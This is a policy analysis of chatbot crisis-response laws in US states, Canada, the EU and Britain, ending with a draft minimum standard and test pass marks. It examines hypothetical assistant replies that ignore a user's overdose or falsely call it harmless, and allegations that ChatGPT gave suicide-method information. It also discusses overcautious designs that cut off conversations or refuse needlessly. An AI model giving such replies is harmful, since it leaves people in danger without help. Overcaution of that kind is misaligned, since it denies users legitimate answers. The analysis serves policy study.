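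The law exempts three kinds of system:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance
- video game bots that can discuss only the game
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses

People use ChatGPT for much more than productivity, so the word "only" keeps it out of the first exemption. A helper built into spreadsheet software has a stronger case for it. But it is unclear whether "used only" refers to what the provider intends or to what users do. If it refers to what users do, the helper could lose its exemption once people started confiding in it.

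The obligation arises when a user expresses "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The man's remark might count if he took the tablets deliberately, but not if he overdosed by accident. Chest pains or a plan to attack a school would not count either.

The operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, or else keep the chatbot from engaging with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The assistant doesn't have to urge anyone to call, so version C, where it gives the man a number and returns to the formula, might comply if the number were for a crisis line. An ambulance or a poison centre would be more useful to someone who has swallowed tablets.

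It is unclear whether a single missed referral breaks the law. A provider will argue that it only has to maintain a protocol, and that a language model's occasional failure doesn't mean the provider had none. A plaintiff will answer that the protocol has to include giving the referral, so a user who never received one didn't get what the law requires. The plaintiff's reading fits the law's purpose better, but it would make providers liable for errors that testing can't eliminate.

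From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of referrals they made, without including any personal information. The referral count is a poor measure of safety because it could rise when more users are in crisis or when the detector becomes more sensitive, and it leaves out everyone the detector missed.

Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Unlike California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute doesn't require a loss of money or property, so users of free assistants can sue. They still have to show that the violation caused the injury, which is difficult if a referral would probably not have changed what they did.

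### New York's AI companion law

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani, in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". They must do so in three ways:

- by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
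- by asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions"
- by sustaining a dialogue about personal matters

The list is joined by "and", so a system has to do all three. ChatGPT plainly does the first and often does the third. Whether it does the second depends on how a court treats a question like "How are you holding up?" at the end of a reply about something else.

A provider can also rely on the word "designed" and on an exemption for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Marketing therefore matters far more in New York than in California. A company that sold its assistant strictly for office work would have a good chance of being exempt. OpenAI's chances are worse, because its advertisements show ChatGPT writing self-care plans. The other exemptions cover customer service and internal business tools.

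*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires AI companion systems to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The bill defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, which excludes an accidental overdose. The "reasonable efforts" standard gives a provider a stronger defense for a single missed referral than it has in California. The operator must also remind users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

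New York doesn't require operators to report referrals, and the law gives users no right to sue. The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

### Laws against posing as a clinician

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using terms or phrases, in their advertising or functionality, that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards enforce it. An assistant that claimed to be a licensed psychologist would break this law, but one that identified itself as an AI and told a user to sleep off an overdose probably would not, because that advice, though dangerous, doesn't imply that a clinician gave it.

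Illinois's 2025 therapy law goes further by banning anyone from offering or providing therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make treatment decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The state regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois definition of therapy includes services to "improve" someone's mental health. Read literally, that could cover an assistant that comforts a lonely user every night. But the law exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy. A provider that offers help with spreadsheets and says plainly that it offers no therapy can also argue that the law doesn't cover it. Idaho's new chatbot law is even easier to satisfy on this point, because it only bars operators from knowingly programming a chatbot to claim explicitly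 that it provides professional mental health care.

Neither the California law nor the Illinois law requires an assistant to do anything in an emergency, so Version A, where the assistant ignores the overdose, complies with both.

### The chatbot laws of 2026

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026. California and New York enacted theirs in 2025, and Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that all of them require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Hawaii's legislature had passed a similar bill, and it was awaiting the governor's signature.

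Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions because they don't require a system to be a companion. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, applies to publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". That describes what ChatGPT does, though the Act doesn't name it. A provider's best objection is that ChatGPT primarily does tasks, and that conversation is only how people ask for them. This objection is stronger under the Iowa Legislature's bill, *S.F. 2417*, which refers to a system's "primary purpose".

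Idaho's law has nine exemptions, including one for a feature inside other software that isn't itself a conversational service. The law probably applies if the man asks ChatGPT about his spreadsheet, but probably not if he types the same words to a helper inside the spreadsheet program. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia's law covers embedded chatbots with no exemption.

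Washington's definition resembles California's but doesn't mention social needs. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a productivity bot loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship and tends to provoke emotional responses. The crisis protocol must cover eating disorders and include reasonable measures against content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". That would cover the information about suicide methods that Adam Raine allegedly received. Violations count as unfair practices under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets private plaintiffs sue only for injury to their business or property, so a bereaved family could not use it to sue over the death.

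Oregon's definition is closer to New York's, but its protocol requires more. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a referral to 988 with a link, followed by "additional intervention" if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. Operators must use clinical best practices to decide what that means. This is a sensible response to long conversations, in which an assistant can repeat a hotline number for months while the user gets worse. But FPF points out that the law doesn't define the intervention, so operators can't tell whether they are expected to involve another person. Individuals can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages. The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

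According to MultiState, only Connecticut and Rhode Island have protocols that also cover threats to other people. These laws usually require referring the user to crisis services, which might calm a potential attacker but would not warn the victim or alert the police.

### New protections for children

California and New York added laws for minors in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI supported California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the same assistants meet the definition under both laws.

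From July 2027, an operator that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm), give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) makes the parental alert optional if the operator provides the crisis line connection, although Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

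The duty to act on a threat begins only when the operator "determines" that one exists. As with the duty to warn others, a company that never looks for threats may never have that duty. The word "imminent" also excludes a child who is planning a suicide for next month, though the general duty to refer suicidal children to a crisis service still applies.

Some of the law's other rules closely match the Raines' allegations. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern. They must also keep it from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over breaches of these rules, and public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation.

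SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The repeal appears to take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacements do. SB 243's crisis protocol still covers users of every age in the meantime.

New York's governor signed the state's law on 28 October, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes every general-purpose assistant. It exempts a productivity tool only if the tool is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". It therefore covers a spreadsheet helper that can also talk about an overdose, however the provider markets it.

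This law protects only minors and mainly prohibits conduct, although its definition would work very well in a crisis-response law. An assistant may not encourage or facilitate a child's suicide, or encourage the child not to seek help, but the law doesn't require it to offer a crisis line. From January 2027, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

### Has federal law displaced any of these statutes?

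Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one (*pre-emption*), but it does not appear to have done so for these statutes. MultiState described comprehensive federal legislation as stalled in mid-2026.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the order does not pre-empt state law the way an act of Congress can. No court appears to have struck down any of the chatbot laws because of the order. The order also called for a federal bill that would override many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. Such a bill would leave Adam's Law in place but could override the parts of SB 243 that protect adults.

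### Using a statute to prove negligence

Even if one of these statutes gives no right to sue, a plaintiff may be able to use it in an ordinary negligence case through negligence per se, which treats violating a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man driving a buggy at night without lights. New York's highest court held that failing without excuse to use the lights the law required was negligence in itself.

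California treats the violation as creating a presumption of carelessness. The plaintiff has to show that:

- the defendant broke the statute
- the violation caused the injury
- the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury
- the victim was one of the people it was meant to protect

A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done. Careful testing would help it show this.

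The third requirement explains why the triggers matter. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading. SB 243 exists to prevent suicide and self-harm, so it would likewise not help the family of someone shot by a user, or a patient who followed bad advice about a blood clot.

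The presumption also concerns breach, and California courts generally require the plaintiff to have a valid negligence claim without it. In *Nally*, the court found that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals, so a family facing that precedent would still have to establish a duty. They could argue that SB 243 supplies one, since the Restatement says a court may base a duty on a statute.

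Not every state allows a claim of negligence per se. Under Washington law, breaking most statutes is only evidence of negligence. Idaho's chatbot law cannot be used "to support a private right of action under any other law", according to the Idaho Legislature, which probably blocks negligence per se. SB 243 leaves other remedies intact, which also means a provider that complies with it can still be negligent, for example if it gives a crisis number and then encourages the user to die.

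At least four of the coordinated California suits plead negligence per se. They all concern events before 2026, so the plaintiffs must rely on older statutes. Other families could try two cited in the Raines' consumer claim, which prohibit assisting a suicide and practising psychology without a licence. Mathias Habib died after SB 243 took effect, but he lived in Lebanon. The law defines an operator as someone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California, so OpenAI would argue that it protects only those users.

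### What European and British rules add

The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability when these distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that exploited a lonely teenager's despair to keep him talking might break that ban. A single false reassurance about tablets is unlikely to count as a manipulative technique.

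The Act classifies software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk only if its provider intended that use, which usually excludes general-purpose assistants. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths, to the authorities, but this duty applies only after the harm has occurred. The Act does not require an assistant to give a user in danger an emergency number.

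Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services that search the web and services where users share content with each other. It largely does not cover private conversations with an assistant that offers neither function, but an assistant that searches the web may count as a search service. The regulator Ofcom's code for large general search services recommends showing crisis information in response to searches about suicide. This recommendation is the nearest British counterpart to SB 243, and it would not cover an accidental overdose either.

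### The statutes compared

| Law | Systems covered | Trigger | Required response | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Protocol with crisis referral | Injured people; $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| New York companion law, in force | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Suicidal thoughts or intentional self-injury | Reasonable efforts to detect and refer | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
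| California AB 489, in force | AI that implies a licensed clinician is giving care | The false implication | None | Licensing boards |
| Illinois therapy law, in force | AI that provides or is offered as therapy | Therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | None | State regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent | 988 referral, then further intervention | Injured people; $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
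| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders | Detection, referral and limits on harmful content | Consumer Protection Act |
| New York minors' law, January 2027 | Almost any generative AI that converses | Harmful features offered to minors | None; bans the features | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
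| Idaho act, July 2027 | Public software that primarily simulates conversation | Suicidal thoughts | Reasonable efforts to refer | Attorney general; $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000, or actual damages if greater |
| California SB 1119, July 2027 | Same as SB 243, for users under 18 | Suicidal content; stronger duty on an imminent threat | Referral, then parental notice or direct crisis connection | Public prosecutors; harmed children |

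None of the laws in the table requires an assistant to respond when an adult describes a heart attack or an accidental overdose. If the man with the spreadsheet overdosed because he miscounted his tablets, an assistant could ignore him and still comply with all of these laws.

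## Comparing proposals for a wider minimum standard

Legislators and professional bodies have proposed closing this gap through six different legal mechanisms, most of which would not change the situation of the man with the spreadsheet.

### A general liability rule: the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue in federal court over harm from AI. It defines every AI system as a "covered product", so courts would not have to decide whether AI is a product in claims under the Act. Developers would be liable for carelessness in design or warnings and for breaking express promises. They would also be strictly liable for a system that is "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

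A plaintiff who challenges a system's design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, though the bill's cross-references leave it unclear whether this applies to strict liability. A system that breaks a product safety law would automatically count as defective for the risks that law addresses. Compliance with such a law would be evidence in the developer's favour but would not by itself defeat the claim. Developers could not use their contract terms to waive users' rights, and states could keep stronger protections.

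According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026, and the bill does not appear to have left committee since.

In version A, where the assistant ignores the overdose, the Act would help the man with his first two problems. He would not have to argue that the assistant is a product, and the no-rescue rule would be a weaker defense against a claim about the design of something the company supplied. He would still have to prove that the design was a proximate cause of his injury, which is as hard under the Act as in negligence.

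A general rule like this remains useful as the technology improves, because reasonable care becomes more demanding. But a provider may not learn what the rule required until a jury decides, years after the conversation.

### Required and banned behaviour: the GUARD Act

Other bills list what a chatbot must or must not do. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, changed substantially in committee. The October 2025 version would have made it an offence to offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide, whatever the user's age. The version reported in May 2026 applies only if the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to kill or injure themselves or commit imminent violence, so the offence would no longer cover a chatbot that urges an adult to commit suicide. The maximum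 fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence.

The bill would also ban minors from using AI companions. A chatbot can count as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". That could describe ChatGPT when a distressed user confides in it, even if the same user also asks it for help with homework. According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, civil liberties and privacy groups call the bill's language overly broad. The ban would protect some teenagers from harmful conversations, but others would lose a place where they might have been told to get help.

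Every public chatbot would have to tell users, at the start of each conversation and regularly afterwards, that it provides no medical or psychological services. Version A complies if that notice appears. In version B, where the assistant calls the overdose harmless, the notice might even help the provider argue that the man should not have believed the assistant.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. Other senators have introduced similar bills on children's use of chatbots, including one from June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026) and one from July that would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm (News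 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

The House passed an online safety package for children on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's bills leave its future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, some covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

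### Reporting threats: Canada after Tumbler Ridge

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, backed a national threshold at which AI companies would have to report people plotting violence, according to 620 CKRM. The federal government's response, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), is less demanding. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

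This threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, since it requires neither a plan nor an imminent attack. But it would be guidance and would not oblige companies to report. Companies would also have to give the Commission their criteria for calling the police, "if any", and the number of times they called them. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

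The best argument against compulsory reporting is that companies would report too much. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that companies usually lack the context the police have, as OpenAI did before Tumbler Ridge. A legal duty would push companies to refer ambiguous conversations, and officers would have to find the missing context. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting law is possible but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

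American experience with another reporting duty supports the worry. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, and the national clearinghouse received more than 20 million reports in 2024. That year, Stanford researchers found that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many contained too little information. Reports of threats would be harder to sort because an angry message, unlike many abusive images, usually isn't evidence of a crime in itself.

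A duty to report only users whom a company's trained reviewers consider dangerous would produce far fewer reports. But the law would also have to require some review, or companies could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers. Public support for reporting seems high. In an April 2026 survey of subscribers to The Logic (2026), 77 per cent of respondents would require companies to report suspected imminent violence, though nearly all had reservations about trusting companies with privacy. Subscribers to a business news site are not a representative sample of Canadians.

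*Crisis help under C-34.* The bill's other main duty is closer to a minimum behaviour standard. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" to direct them to crisis services. The services must suit the situation, be available at that moment and put the user in touch with a human. This is better than giving only a hotline number, which may go unanswered or reach the wrong service.

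The duty still depends on the user's thoughts or intentions, so it would not arise if the man miscounted his tablets. If he took them on purpose, version A would probably reveal a failure to comply. A duty to report threats to the police would not help him in either case, because he is no danger to anyone else.

"Interrupt" could also produce bad replies, because a cautious company might cut off every conversation that mentions suicide. The bill offers little protection against this. For social media, the duty to reduce harmful content doesn't require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot duties contain no such provision, though the Commission must consider free expression when it makes regulations.

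Critics also fear surveillance. An opinion article in the Epoch Times warns that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue, give companies every incentive to err on the side of caution. Supporters can point out that the bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, although software still has to detect a suicidal message before it can respond. But an assistant already processes every message to answer it, so a duty to answer well does not itself reduce privacy. Users lose privacy when a person reads the conversation or passes it on.

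C-34's definition of a chatbot depends on what the system can do, as California's does, and probably includes ChatGPT. The bill applies only to services that exceed a user threshold, which the government has yet to set, or that the government designates as risky. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) therefore predicts that the precise scope will remain unknown until draft regulations appear. In early December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The committee will consider amendments in the new year, and the government has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass.

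### Medical approval and professional standards

Another approach would treat some answers as professional work. New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in 2025, would bar a chatbot's owner from letting it give "substantive" advice in fields such as medicine and psychology if it would be a crime for a person to give that advice without a licence. Users could sue, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human would not be a defence. The bill does not appear to have become law.

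In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system prescribe drugs if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. That bill does not appear to have left committee either. It would set a demanding test for a system that plans someone's doses, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Bowen Wan, but would not require any system to respond to an emergency.

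An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. It considered chatbots that a company would offer as treatment for conditions such as depression, so the discussion did not solve the problem of intended use for general-purpose assistants. Congress could instead require approval for particular functions, such as setting a dose, regardless of how the company markets the assistant.

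These proposals target answers like version B. They would not change version A, in which the assistant ignores the overdose and so gives no medical answer. They might even encourage it, since a provider afraid of being accused of practising medicine has a reason to keep its assistant from mentioning the tablets. The sensible fix is to exempt emergency information. Telling someone to ring an ambulance requires no licence, and the law should make clear that it never counts as professional advice.

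Approval can also cost so much that companies withdraw their products. Woebot, a therapy chatbot built on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Her account is a reason to require approval only for answers that do a clinician's work, though one company's experience doesn't prove that approval costs too much.

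### Protection for certified or helpful providers

The proposals so far rely on the threat of liability, but some legislators would instead offer providers protection from it. California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI systems under state oversight, and given developers of certified systems a defence in suits over personal injury or property damage. It does not appear to have become law. Utah has enacted a narrower version for mental health chatbots, which gives a company a defence to claims of unlicensed practice if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it.

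Certification could prevent many replies like version A if the certifier tested for them. But if the assistant passed and then ignored the man's overdose, certification would weaken his claim. Private certifiers may also compete for customers by setting easy tests. The AI LEAD Act treats compliance as evidence but never as a complete defence. This avoids most of that problem but rewards good behaviour less.

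Immunity for good-faith crisis help addresses the fear that offering a safeguard creates a duty to run it well. No bill devoted to this kind of immunity for AI assistants seems to have advanced. Congress could copy the protection for companies that report child sexual abuse material, which covers their reports but not intentional misconduct or recklessness. For assistants, it could cover an unnecessary ambulance call or a late alert to a relative. It should not cover the assistant's own statements about the danger, because that would protect version B. It would not affect version A, because the assistant offered no help.

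### Professional guidance

The American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It advises people not to rely on them for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, and calls for safeguards against unhealthy dependence and extra protection for vulnerable users. The advisory is not legally binding, but a plaintiff could offer it as evidence of risks that a careful provider should have known about, much as courts admit evidence of industry custom.

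Guidance can change as soon as the evidence does, and it takes few resources to write. But a general warning against using chatbots as therapists is too general to help an engineer decide how a spreadsheet helper should answer a remark about pills. The outcome in Version A would be the same, although a more specific advisory on emergencies might influence a jury.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Systems covered | Trigger | Required act | Can compliance be measured? | Enforcer | Typical error |
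|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | All AI systems | Harm from a defect or carelessness | Reasonable care; no unreasonably dangerous defects | Only after the event | Injured people; state and federal attorneys general | Uncertainty, then overcaution |
| GUARD Act | Public chatbots; stricter rules for companions | Use by minors; start of any chat | Notices, age checks, no inducing minors to self-harm or violence | Mostly | Federal and state attorneys general | Shutting out teenagers; ignoring adults |
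| Compulsory threat reports | Depends on the law | Suspected violence | Tell the police | Partly; missed threats stay hidden | Depends on the law | Reporting innocent users |
| C-34 crisis duty | Large or designated chatbots | Suicidal thoughts or intent to cause serious harm | Interrupt and direct to a human service | Yes, by testing | Digital Safety Commission | Closing conversations; missing accidents |
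| New York's S7263 | Chatbots | Advice that requires a licence | Withhold the advice | Partly; the boundary is unclear | Injured users | Refusing useful questions |
| Certification (SB 813) | Systems whose developers apply | An application | Pass the certifier's tests | Yes | Certifiers, then courts | Easy tests |
| Good-faith immunity | Providers that offer crisis help | An attempt to help | None | Not applicable | Courts | Protecting careless help |
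| APA advisory | Chatbots and wellness apps | Use for mental health | None; gives advice | No | Nobody | Too general to apply |

Only C-34 would clearly require a different reply in version A, and only if the overdose was deliberate. The AI LEAD Act might help the man recover damages, though he would still have to prove causation. A legislature that wanted to cover accidents, heart attacks and gradual conversations would have to write new rules.

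### A draft rule

Such a rule could apply to any public assistant that can respond outside one fixed purpose, however the provider markets it. The provider would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that, when a user's messages would lead a reasonable reader to think someone may soon die or suffer serious physical injury, the assistant:

- urges the user, before dealing with anything else, to get emergency or crisis help suited to the danger, and gives a working way to reach it
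- gives no help that increases the danger, and no unfounded reassurance
- remains available, and returns to the danger until the messages suggest that it has passed or help has arrived

Version A fails the first requirement, and version B fails both the first and the second. Version C also fails the first, because the assistant gives the man a phone number and returns to the formula without urging him to call. The assistant could still fix his formula after urging him to call.

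Exempting products because of how they are marketed would defeat the purpose of a minimum standard. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules so that some of their key products are exempt. The draft would exempt only tools that cannot discuss subjects outside their specialty, an idea taken from the GUARD Act and New York's new law on minors.

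The draft's trigger is danger, so it doesn't matter whether the man meant to take the tablets. The word "soon" excludes an uncle's death in 2009 and worries about cholesterol. Because the draft refers to "messages", the danger can become apparent over a conversation even if no single line is alarming. A provider can fairly object that "reasonable reader" is vague. The regulator could reduce the vagueness by publishing a few hundred examples that do and don't meet the trigger, including fiction, jokes and exam questions.

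An assistant could satisfy a badly written minimum standard by pasting hotline numbers into every sad conversation, but this would help few people. In a 2019 randomised trial on the peer-support app Koko, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock found that only about 22 per cent of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the services the app offered. Some users then received a short automated exercise about what was stopping them. Among those who answered a later survey, users who had received the exercise were 23 per cent more likely to report having used a crisis service. Fewer than half answered, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that how an assistant offers help matters as well as whether it does.

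The third requirement is meant to prevent the opposite failure, a refusal that abandons the person. An assistant that replied "I can't discuss this" and closed the chat would break the rule even if it had first given the right phone number. An assistant could still refuse to describe methods of suicide.

### Pass marks for single messages and long conversations

The rule requires reasonable steps, so a single bad reply would not breach it. A regulator would need a way to tell a careful provider from one that only has a good policy document. The regulator could run a standard set of tests on conversations the provider has not seen. The pass marks below are illustrative.

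| Test | Sample | Standard to prove | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear danger in a single message | 1,000 messages | Correct at least 99 per cent of the time | 4 |
| Danger that emerges in a long conversation | 500 conversations | Correct in at least 95 per cent | 16 |
| Ordinary requests | 10,000 conversations | False alarms in at most 0.1 per cent | 4 |
| Alarming subjects without danger, such as a novelist's questions | 1,000 conversations | False alarms in at most 5 per cent | 38 |

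The allowed failures are lower than the percentages suggest because an assistant can, by luck, fail less often in a test than it usually does. An assistant that fails 1 per cent of the time would average 10 failures in 1,000 messages, and would make four or fewer in only about 3 per cent of such tests. The other limits work the same way, so an assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. This arithmetic requires 1,000 different messages, because asking the same question 1,000 times would show little beyond how consistently the assistant answers it.

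A long conversation should count as one result, and fail if the assistant misses clear danger or helps with harm at any point. If each reply were scored separately, 199 good replies could hide one serious failure. The standard for long conversations is lower because the signs of danger are less obvious. The regulator should also publish scores by language and type of emergency, since a high average could hide poor replies in Chinese or about strokes.

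Graders should answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply urged the user to call for help and whether the phone number it gave works. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about overall quality in roughly a quarter of cases, which is far too often to apply a 99 per cent pass mark reliably. Nobody has shown that current assistants can meet these standards, so a regulator should test the leading ones before setting the pass marks. If none passed, it could set lower marks at first and raise them on a published timetable.

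The test could go out of date because models and users' slang will change. If the statute contains only the three duties, the regulator can replace the test conversations every year and retest models after major changes. But leaving the details to regulators causes delay. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that C-34 leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations, and quotes an opposition MP who cited a government estimate that getting the regulator working would take 12 to 18 months or more. A legislature could avoid that gap by putting temporary pass marks in the statute, to apply until the regulator sets its own.

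*What passing would mean.* A pass could count as evidence of reasonable care when an assistant fails to notice danger, but it should carry little weight when the assistant makes the danger worse, as in version B. Failing could lead to an order to fix the problem, then penalties. Even under this rule, the man in version A might not be compensated, because he would still have to prove causation. A regulator would not need to prove causation, because it would be enforcing the standard for all users.

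### The limit on false alarms

A provider could pass the danger tests by treating every headache as an emergency, so the rule also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger. In a million conversations, an assistant that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones raises 950 correct alarms. If it also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the others, it adds 9,990 false ones, and fewer than one alarm in 10 is correct. At the 0.1 per cent limit, false alarms fall to 999 and nearly half of all alarms are correct.

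That accuracy is high enough for a sentence urging someone to call for help, but far too low for sending the police automatically. A mistaken alarm takes up a few seconds of the user's time, although people would learn to skip the sentence if it appeared constantly. The draft therefore covers only what the assistant writes and leaves alerting relatives or the authorities to separate rules with human review, which also answers much of the surveillance objection.

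The limit for alarming subjects is looser because those conversations are hard to judge. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose can tolerate occasionally being asked whether someone is in danger. But she should still get an answer if her question is clearly professional, so the regulator should count needless refusals as false alarms.

### Small providers and open-weight models

Running the tests is fairly cheap. If the long conversations average 50 replies each and the other tests need one reply per item, the assistant has to write about 37,000 replies. At a cent each, that is $370. Clinicians might spend half an hour on each long conversation and two minutes on each dangerous single message, for a total of about 283 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $28,300. Software could screen the rest for false alarms. Both prices are invented, and retraining a model that fails would cost far more, but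 a serious company could afford the testing itself.

Complying with many different rules might be worse. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that differing state laws complicate compliance without protecting children well. The think tank behind the paper generally favours lighter regulation of technology, but the warning is a good argument for a shared test. States could accept one another's test results even if they kept their own penalties.

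Small companies often build on a large developer's model. The rule could let them rely on the developer's test results if they keep the safety instructions and filters the model was tested with, and make them test again if they remove any. All providers would owe the three duties, but only those above a threshold, perhaps a million monthly users, would need formal tests every year. The regulator could also test a smaller service that caused concern, much as Canada could designate one under C-34.

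An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot see the conversations, correct copies already downloaded, or stop people from removing the safeguards. The duty should therefore fall on whoever offers an assistant to the public, as it does under the GUARD Act. The standard could require the developer to publish test results and recommended safety instructions when it releases the model.

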